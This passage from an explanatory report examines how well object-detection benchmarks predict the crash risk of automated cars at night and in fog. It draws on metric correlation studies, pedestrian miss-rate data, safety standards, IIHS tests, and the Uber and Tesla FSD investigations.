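| Average change in planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Ordinary AP did well, and better than the two planner-centred measures in the lower rows. Giving nearby objects more weight in AP raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself and used only one planner. With 16 detectors, the 95% interval around the 0.81 correlation is roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so the order of the metrics is uncertain. Eight of the 16 were half-trained versions of the other eight, which probably widened the range of quality and made the correlations higher than they would be among fully trained detectors.

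*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker link for mAP than earlier work did. The correlation with the simulated collision rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for the paper's own metric. That metric gives a lower score when a predicted box leaves part of an object uncovered or places it too far away. If a truck is 10 m away and the detector puts it at 12.5 m, the distance part of the score is 0.8, but a box at 8 m gets no distance penalty. Liao and colleagues also used a similar principle in training, with more weight on the near side of each object, and reduced the collision rate of a complete driving model by nearly 30%. The correlations need an independent check because the same team designed the metric and compared it with the others.

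For models that plan the driving themselves, simple offline errors have been poor predictors of driving quality. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that errors in predicting an expert driver's actions correlated very weakly with driving quality, and *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found an even weaker link in a larger simulation. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the distance between planned and recorded paths had no significant correlation with driving scores (−0.36), while a score that checks the planned path for collisions, progress and other factors had a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. These studies evaluate planning rather than perception, but they show that some offline scores predict driving quality much better than others.

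Rare events are hard to measure in closed-loop tests. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares ways of choosing which parts of a camera image a detector should examine closely, using 465 simulated drives for each. There were two preventable collisions with the proposed method and six when the detector ran on the full-resolution image. If the two approaches were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time. The paper states that the experiment describes braking behaviour, not driving safety.

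These correlations all compare different detectors under the same conditions, whereas the claim about night compares one model under two conditions. Lower AP tends to go with more collisions across detectors, but an equal drop in AP after dark may not add the same number, because traffic, speeds and the types of error all change at night. Lidar also supplies its own light, so the study by Schreier and colleagues can't show what happens when a camera loses daylight.

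### People missed in the dark

More direct evidence comes from counting the pedestrians that detectors miss by day and by night. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 real street images. They labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and used existing labels for skin tone. The table gives the average share of pedestrians missed, from the revised version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*:

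| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The miss rate for adults doubles at night. The adults counted are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so the figures leave out the hardest cases. The day and night images are not paired, so part of the increase may come from differences in cities and cameras. Miss rates also vary by detector. At night, Faster R-CNN missed 7% of adults, while PRNet, which was designed to detect pedestrians, missed 73%.

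Detectors do worse on children than on adults in every dataset, and Li and colleagues suggest that children's size is one reason. If a detector needs a person to be 150 pixels tall, then with the focal length of 2,000 pixels used above, it detects a 1.7 m adult from 23 m away but a 1.1 m child only from 15 m. A car travelling at 50 km/h would stop in time for the adult but hit the child. The exact rate for children at night is uncertain because the percentages are based on only 71 children.

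The difference between men and women appears only at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women. The paper does not establish why.

The first version of the paper reported that detectors missed people with darker skin 7.5 percentage points more often, rising to 9.9 points at night. In the revised version, the average difference is 0.4 points in the other direction and not statistically significant. King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), gives the original figure. According to Futurism's *Pedestrian Problem*, an earlier Georgia Tech study found that accuracy was 5% lower for people with darker skin, even after the researchers allowed for the time of day. The evidence is therefore mixed for skin tone but consistent for age.

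Crash statistics are consistent with the miss rates at night. According to Carrier Management (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. These braking systems differ from the research models discussed here, and many also use radar.

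### Confident errors and abstentions

A planner needs to know how far it can trust each detection. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Deshmukh and colleagues include calibration on the target domain among the conditions that an adapted detector should meet. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the boxes into groups by confidence:

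ECE = Σ (n_g / N) · |share correct in g − mean confidence in g|,

where n_g is the number of boxes in group g and N is the total. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9 and 100 with 0.5. By day, 90 and 50 of them are correct and the ECE is zero. At night, if 60 and 45 are correct, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.175. A correction fitted to daytime images would not help, because by day there was nothing to correct.

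The ECE covers only the boxes the detector returns, so a pedestrian it misses doesn't affect the ECE. For pedestrians, a more useful check is how often a region the model confidently labels as empty road contains someone.

Such errors matter because a collision is much worse than an unnecessary slowdown. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the car should slow down whenever the probability that someone is in its path exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If the model puts that probability at 1 in 10,000 for a dark stretch of road, when the real figure for such stretches is 1 in 100, the car drives on at full speed. Had the model marked the stretch as unreadable, the planner could have slowed the car, which is why Sakaridis and colleagues reward abstention in their uncertainty-aware IoU.

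Abstaining has drawbacks too. A car that slows down for every dark patch would hardly move on an unlit road, and an abstention doesn't help if the planner ignores it. Test results should therefore include how much of the car's path the model marks as unreadable and its errors on the rest.

### What paintings can tell about a car

A poor score on Watercolor2k or Comic2k suggests that a detector depends on the textures and small contours of photographs. On the road, that dependence might matter when a person wears a carnival costume or walks under a large umbrella. The art score is a reason to test such cases, but it doesn't measure how often they occur or how the detector would handle them. It is even less informative about night driving, and among the nine training methods that Benelmostafa and Baroud tested, watercolour scores had little relation to scores in bad weather.

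A detector that scores well on art may also mistake pictures of people for pedestrians. In Watercolor2k, a detector earns points for drawing a box around a picture of a person, but on the road it should not treat a figure on a billboard or the side of a bus as a pedestrian. A larger-than-life figure makes this mistake worse if the car estimates distance from the height of the box. A figure 3.4 m tall on a poster 40 m away looks as tall as a real person at 20 m, which is just inside the stopping distance at 50 km/h.

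Whether this leads to braking depends on the rest of the system. Lidar would show a flat surface at 40 m, and tracking would show that the figure on the bus moves exactly with the bus. An art benchmark tests neither. A direct test would use street images with posters and painted vehicles, and measure how often the detector reports a pedestrian on them.

### An early warning, not a crash rate

The best argument for benchmarks is that they find problems early and quickly. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate a detector's offline scores and three days to drive it through the simulated routes. A team can run a night benchmark before any car goes on the road and repeat it after every change to the model. If the IoU for persons falls by half at night, waiting for crashes to confirm the problem would be reckless. The benchmark is useful even if it doesn't predict the number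 of crashes, as long as it leads someone to look at the missed pedestrians.

The argument against reading the gap as risk is that risk depends on quantities no image benchmark measures. A simple breakdown for pedestrians is

collisions per km = encounters per km × share detected too late × share of those that end in a collision.

Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in its path once per 1,000 km by day and once per 5,000 km at night, because fewer people are out. It detects 1% of these pedestrians too late by day and 5% at night, and half of the late detections end in a collision. The car then has five collisions per million kilometres both by day and at night. It is no more dangerous per kilometre at night, although each pedestrian in its path is five times as likely to be hit.

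A fall in mIoU doesn't measure any of the three factors. Video of pedestrians at known distances can supply the second, and closed-loop tests can help with the third. The first has to come from data on the roads and hours in which the car will drive. A good benchmark score can't replace these figures either, because a model can gain ten points on sky and vegetation and still detect people as late as before.

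## Deciding whether a system may drive at night or in fog

A carmaker can't learn from public benchmarks how often its system would detect a pedestrian too late on a dark road, so it has to measure this with its own car. It first defines the conditions in which the system may drive. It then records and labels data in those conditions and reports the system's results for each condition separately. Next, it tests the whole car on a track, decides what the car will do when the light or weather gets worse, and monitors the cars it has sold.

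Three standards cover this work. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though no part has failed, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers parts that use machine learning and the data behind them. UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and requires a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. None of the three sets a minimum mIoU or AP, so the maker has to choose its own limits and justify them.

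### Conditions the car can check

An operational design domain that simply includes "night" is too vague to test. A better one might allow streets with working lamps, speeds up to 50 km/h, and fog only if visibility is at least 200 m. The car must be able to check each limit while it drives. A map can show which streets have lamps, but the car has to estimate visibility from its own sensors, and if the estimate is wrong, it can leave the domain without detecting that it has. UL 4600 therefore calls for an explanation of how the vehicle detects that it is leaving its domain and what it does next.

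Under ISO 21448, the maker looks for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that lead a system to behave dangerously even though no part of it has failed. Examples might be a low sun over a wet road or an oncoming headlight directly behind a pedestrian. The maker tests known conditions and searches for unknown ones, both on the road and in simulation.

The highest safe speed depends on the distance d at which the system reliably detects a person. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

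v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad),

where t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. Suppose tests on unlit roads give d = 25 m. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², the car can drive at up to 56 km/h and still stop in time. On a wet road where it brakes at only 4 m/s², the limit is 44 km/h.

### Data from the car's own cameras

The clear-day tests on ACDC showed that a change of camera and streets can reduce accuracy even in good light. The maker should therefore record test footage with the production car's camera, windscreen, exposure settings and headlights. Driving each route by day as well shows how much of any loss of accuracy comes from the dark.

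The recording car needs a lidar even if the production car won't have one, because annotators will need its readings to label the darkest images, as they did for MUSES. Encounters with pedestrians on dark roads are rare, so the team will have to stage many of them on a closed road, with adult and child dummies in dark and light clothing at measured distances.

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for the maker to specify what the data must contain, check that the data meet that specification, and keep them up to date after release. "Varied night scenes" is too vague to check, so the maker needs a countable requirement, such as "at least 300 approaches to pedestrians on unlit roads, a third of them in dark clothing".

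### A separate result for each condition

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the US. In a 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, the agency asks for figures that any maker could report, including the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. For conditions that vary in strength, NHTSA also asks for the measured visibility or fog density.

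Suppose a maker counts how often its car detects a pedestrian too late to stop from 50 km/h, and decides to accept a rate of at most 2%. The last column of the table gives the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

| Condition | Approaches | Late detections | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Night, lit street | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
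| Night, unlit road | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Night, rain | 40 | 0 | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| **All** | **1,540** | **8** | **0.5%** | **0.9%** |

The car's overall rate of late detections is well below the 2% limit, but only because two thirds of the approaches took place on clear days. On unlit roads, the car exceeds the limit. It had no late detections in 40 approaches in the rain, but the maker would need 149 approaches without one to show that the car meets the limit there. On this evidence, the car may drive at night only on lit streets in dry weather.

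Splitting the results further by distance and class quickly increases the number of approaches needed. Four levels of light, four kinds of weather and three kinds of road user make 48 combinations, and 149 approaches for each add up to more than 7,000. A maker can reduce the number by excluding some combinations from the operational design domain, which is more honest than assuming that they resemble the tested ones. The maker also has to report needless braking in each condition, because a system that brakes for every shadow would have no late detections.

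### Braking tests on a dark track

Track tests check the headlights, camera, software and brakes together. IIHS, whose crash data showed almost no benefit from pedestrian braking on dark roads, published its first night ratings in 2022. In the crossing test, an adult-sized dummy moves across the road. In the parallel test, the dummy is in the lane ahead, facing away from the car. According to Automotive Fleet, the car travels at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h) in the crossing test and at 25 and 37 mph (40 and 60 km/h) in the parallel test, and each test is run five times on a dry road.

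IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* describes how cars below the top rating did:

| Rating and headlights | Crossing, 19 km/h | Crossing, 40 km/h | Parallel, 40 km/h | Parallel, 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced, high beams | Most avoided the dummy | Most avoided it | Most avoided it | None avoided it |
| Advanced, low beams | Most struggled | Most struggled | Most struggled | None avoided it |
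| Basic | Some avoided it | None avoided it | Some avoided it | None avoided it |

Cars that received no credit hardly slowed down in several of the tests. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy at every speed with both low and high beams.

Headlights affect human drivers too. According to IIHS, vehicles with headlights rated good for visibility have 23% fewer night-time pedestrian crashes than vehicles with headlights rated poor. About 17% of the headlight systems tested on 2026 models were still rated marginal or poor. A maker that sells one car with several kinds of headlights should therefore test the system with the weakest ones.

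Newer cars do better. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs* covers a later batch of electric vehicles. Every model earned a good or acceptable rating for pedestrian braking, and most of the test conditions were at night. A car can earn a good rating without stopping every time, because the method in IIHS's *Front crash prevention* gives points for the average speed reduction over three runs at each speed. At 37 mph, cars also earn points for warning the driver at least 2.1 s before impact. A car 2.1 s from impact is 35 m from the dummy and needs nearly 20 m to brake, so the driver has about 0.9 s to react.

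A few successful runs are also weak evidence. At 95% confidence, a car that avoids the dummy in five out of five runs could still have a failure rate as high as 45%. It takes 59 successful runs with no failures to bring that upper limit below 5%. IIHS compares too many models to run each test 59 times, but a maker deciding about its own car could do so.

### The delayed US standard

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The standard is stricter than a rating based on average speed reduction. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). NHTSA estimated that the standard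 would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. It cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline applies until NHTSA adopts the change, although the headline of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final.

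Carmakers and safety groups draw opposite conclusions from such weaknesses. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the industry's main association, which sued in early 2025, considers the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. The association's main example is the requirement to avoid vehicles ahead at 62 mph, not the night tests. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Boursorama adds that 20 carmakers had fitted automatic braking to at least 95% of their vehicles by late 2023. A buyer therefore learns little about a car's performance at night from knowing that it has automatic braking.

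### A pedestrian the sensors registered

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's radar and lidar had registered her more than five seconds earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the approach in its 2019 report:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
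|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar registers her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The lidar registers her, and the software classifies her as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The class alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software recognises the danger but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds a warning and begins to slow gently |
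| 0 | The car hits her at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it often treated her as stationary although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent needless braking, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

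At 2.6 s before impact, the car was about 52 m away and travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed 39 m to stop. A detection test that checked only whether a box covered Herzberg could have counted her as found, so a deployment test also has to record changes in her assigned class and predicted path until the car brakes.

### When the cameras can't see

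A system also needs a fallback for conditions outside its operational design domain. A driverless vehicle can slow down and stop in a safe place. A driver assistance system usually hands control to the driver, which works only if the warning comes early enough. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 3 s to look up and brake covers 83 m before the car starts to slow down.

NHTSA is investigating late and missing warnings from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only assistance system that a driver must supervise. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian.

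By the time NHTSA closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

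On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla had begun work on an update to its warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

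Tesla has been more confident in public. In April 2025 it said that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", removes the loss of vision caused by glare. In its July letter, NHTSA also quotes Tesla's statement that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions" and a statement by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD can operate "in all conditions". The agency asks Tesla whether each statement matches what the system can do. Tesla's website states in smaller print that drivers must supervise the system and that it does not make the car autonomous.

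NHTSA sent that letter on 2 July 2026 and asked for answers by 12 August. When it sent the letter, it had neither closed the case nor ordered a recall. It asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requested any safety studies. It also asked how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the warning software, and how many true and false alarms the software produced.

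Any maker can also measure how long its system takes to recognise a hazard and warn the driver, and how much time the driver then has to respond. Suppose a dust cloud comes into view 6 s before the car would reach it. If the system takes 2 s to recognise the dust and another second to warn the driver, the driver has 3 s left. A driver who needs all 3 s to respond starts braking only at the edge of the cloud. It would be better if the car slowed down as soon as the system recognised the dust, without waiting for the driver.

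The case concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes darkness that headlights can overcome, so the findings don't show how well FSD drives on an ordinary clear night. The agency's documents rely on crash records, warning times and Tesla's internal data, and don't cite a score on any public benchmark.

### Radar, lidar and thermal cameras

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that radar might have helped in these crashes, because fog, dust and glare have little effect on it. It also quotes Musk, who defended removing radar by writing that Tesla's cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information, and that people drive with only eyes and a brain.

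This defence is partly reasonable, because a weak second sensor can cause false alarms, and the software has to decide which sensor to trust when they disagree. The Tempe car had radar and lidar and still failed. The comparison with people is less convincing for night driving, since human drivers are involved in most pedestrian deaths in the dark. A car could also use sensors that people don't have.

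Tests of production cars only partly support the use of radar at night. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes night tests of a small group of cars. The Volkswagen Taos, which uses only radar, did about as well in the dark as by day, but it had the worst daytime result. The others generally fell from the top rating by day to the middle one at night with high beams, and to the lowest with low beams. The two best at night, the Toyota C-HR and the Ford Bronco Sport, combine a camera with radar. IIHS notes that the benefit of radar varied, and the cars also differed in software, brakes and headlights.

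Lidar works in the dark, though fog and snow weaken it. How a system combines its sensors can matter as much as which sensors it has. In the nuScenes comparison by Kaul and colleagues, combining lidar with cameras led to far fewer false car detections but more missed cars.

*IAF-Net* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) finds the road by combining features from a camera image and a depth map, using weights that add up to one and depend on the brightness of the scene. In dark scenes it tends to rely more on depth. This adaptive weighting raised the best F-score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.70 percentage points in a test with 40% of the training data. The gain is small and applies to detecting road surfaces, not pedestrians. Weighting by brightness could also fail in fog or glare, when a bright image may contain very little information.

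Thermal cameras detect the heat people give off, so they don't need street lamps or headlights. In 2015, Hwang, Park and colleagues reported in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* that adding thermal images to an older detector reduced its average miss rate by 15% across day and night scenes. A current detector might gain more or less. People are harder to distinguish in thermal images when their surroundings are as warm as they are. Ordinary glass also blocks the radiation, so the camera can't sit behind the windscreen.

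A maker needs to know how much an extra sensor changes late detections and needless braking on its own car, which none of these results shows. The most direct way to find out is to record all the sensors together on the same approaches and run the software with and without the extra sensor. If radar reduces late detections on unlit roads from 4% to 1% without increasing needless braking, the case for fitting it is strong. If it helps only in fog that the operational design domain already excludes, its main use may be to help the car detect that it has entered such fog.

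### Crash rates and monitoring

In 2020, 76% of pedestrian deaths in the US occurred in darkness, although only 25% of traffic did, according to the Federal Highway Administration's leaflet *Lighting for Pedestrian Safety* (2022). Per unit of traffic, the death rate in darkness was therefore (76/25) / (24/75), or about 9.5, times the rate in other light. Pedestrian deaths in darkness rose by 63% between 2010 and 2020, from 3,030 to 4,951, while those in other light rose by 21%, according to figures in the National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025).

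Factors other than darkness contribute to the ratio of 9.5. The National Academies note that wide main roads built for daytime traffic are emptier at night, which encourages drivers to go faster when they can't see as far. Alcohol and fatigue probably add to the difference. Traffic volume also includes only vehicles, so if fewer people walk at night, the risk each time a car meets a pedestrian rises by a factor of more than 9.5.

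These figures cover human drivers on all kinds of roads, so a maker can't compare its system's crash rate with them directly. A system that drives only on lit streets at 50 km/h should have fewer deaths per kilometre than the national average even if it drives no better than a person. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same streets at the same hours.

Deaths are also too rare to guide an early decision. Americans drove about 2.9 trillion miles in 2020. If a quarter of those miles were in the dark, there were about 6.8 pedestrian deaths per billion miles driven in the dark. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. To show that its pedestrian death rate is no worse than the national average in the dark, a fleet would have to drive about 440 million miles (700 million km) in the dark without killing a pedestrian.

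Makers therefore need warning signs that appear sooner. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when an assumption in the safety case is wrong. One useful indicator that needs no human labels is the distance at which a car first detects a pedestrian. If that distance is 10 m on a straight, open road, the pedestrian was almost certainly in view earlier. The software can log each distance along with the light, weather and speed, and the maker can compare the logs with its track results.

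This indicator leaves out people the car never detects. Hard braking or sudden steering by the driver can reveal some of them, and a few cars with extra sensors can reveal others. NHTSA found labelling problems at Tesla, which is a reason to record the conditions from the first day. A maker has to sort its incidents by fog, glare and darkness to see which kind is getting worse.

ISO 21448 also covers monitoring after release, when an update to the software or camera can invalidate earlier results. Suppose the car from the earlier example is allowed to drive on lit streets at night, and after an update the logs show late detections in 3% of approaches there, above the accepted 2%. The maker should then switch off night driving in the updated cars until it has found the cause and repeated the tests.
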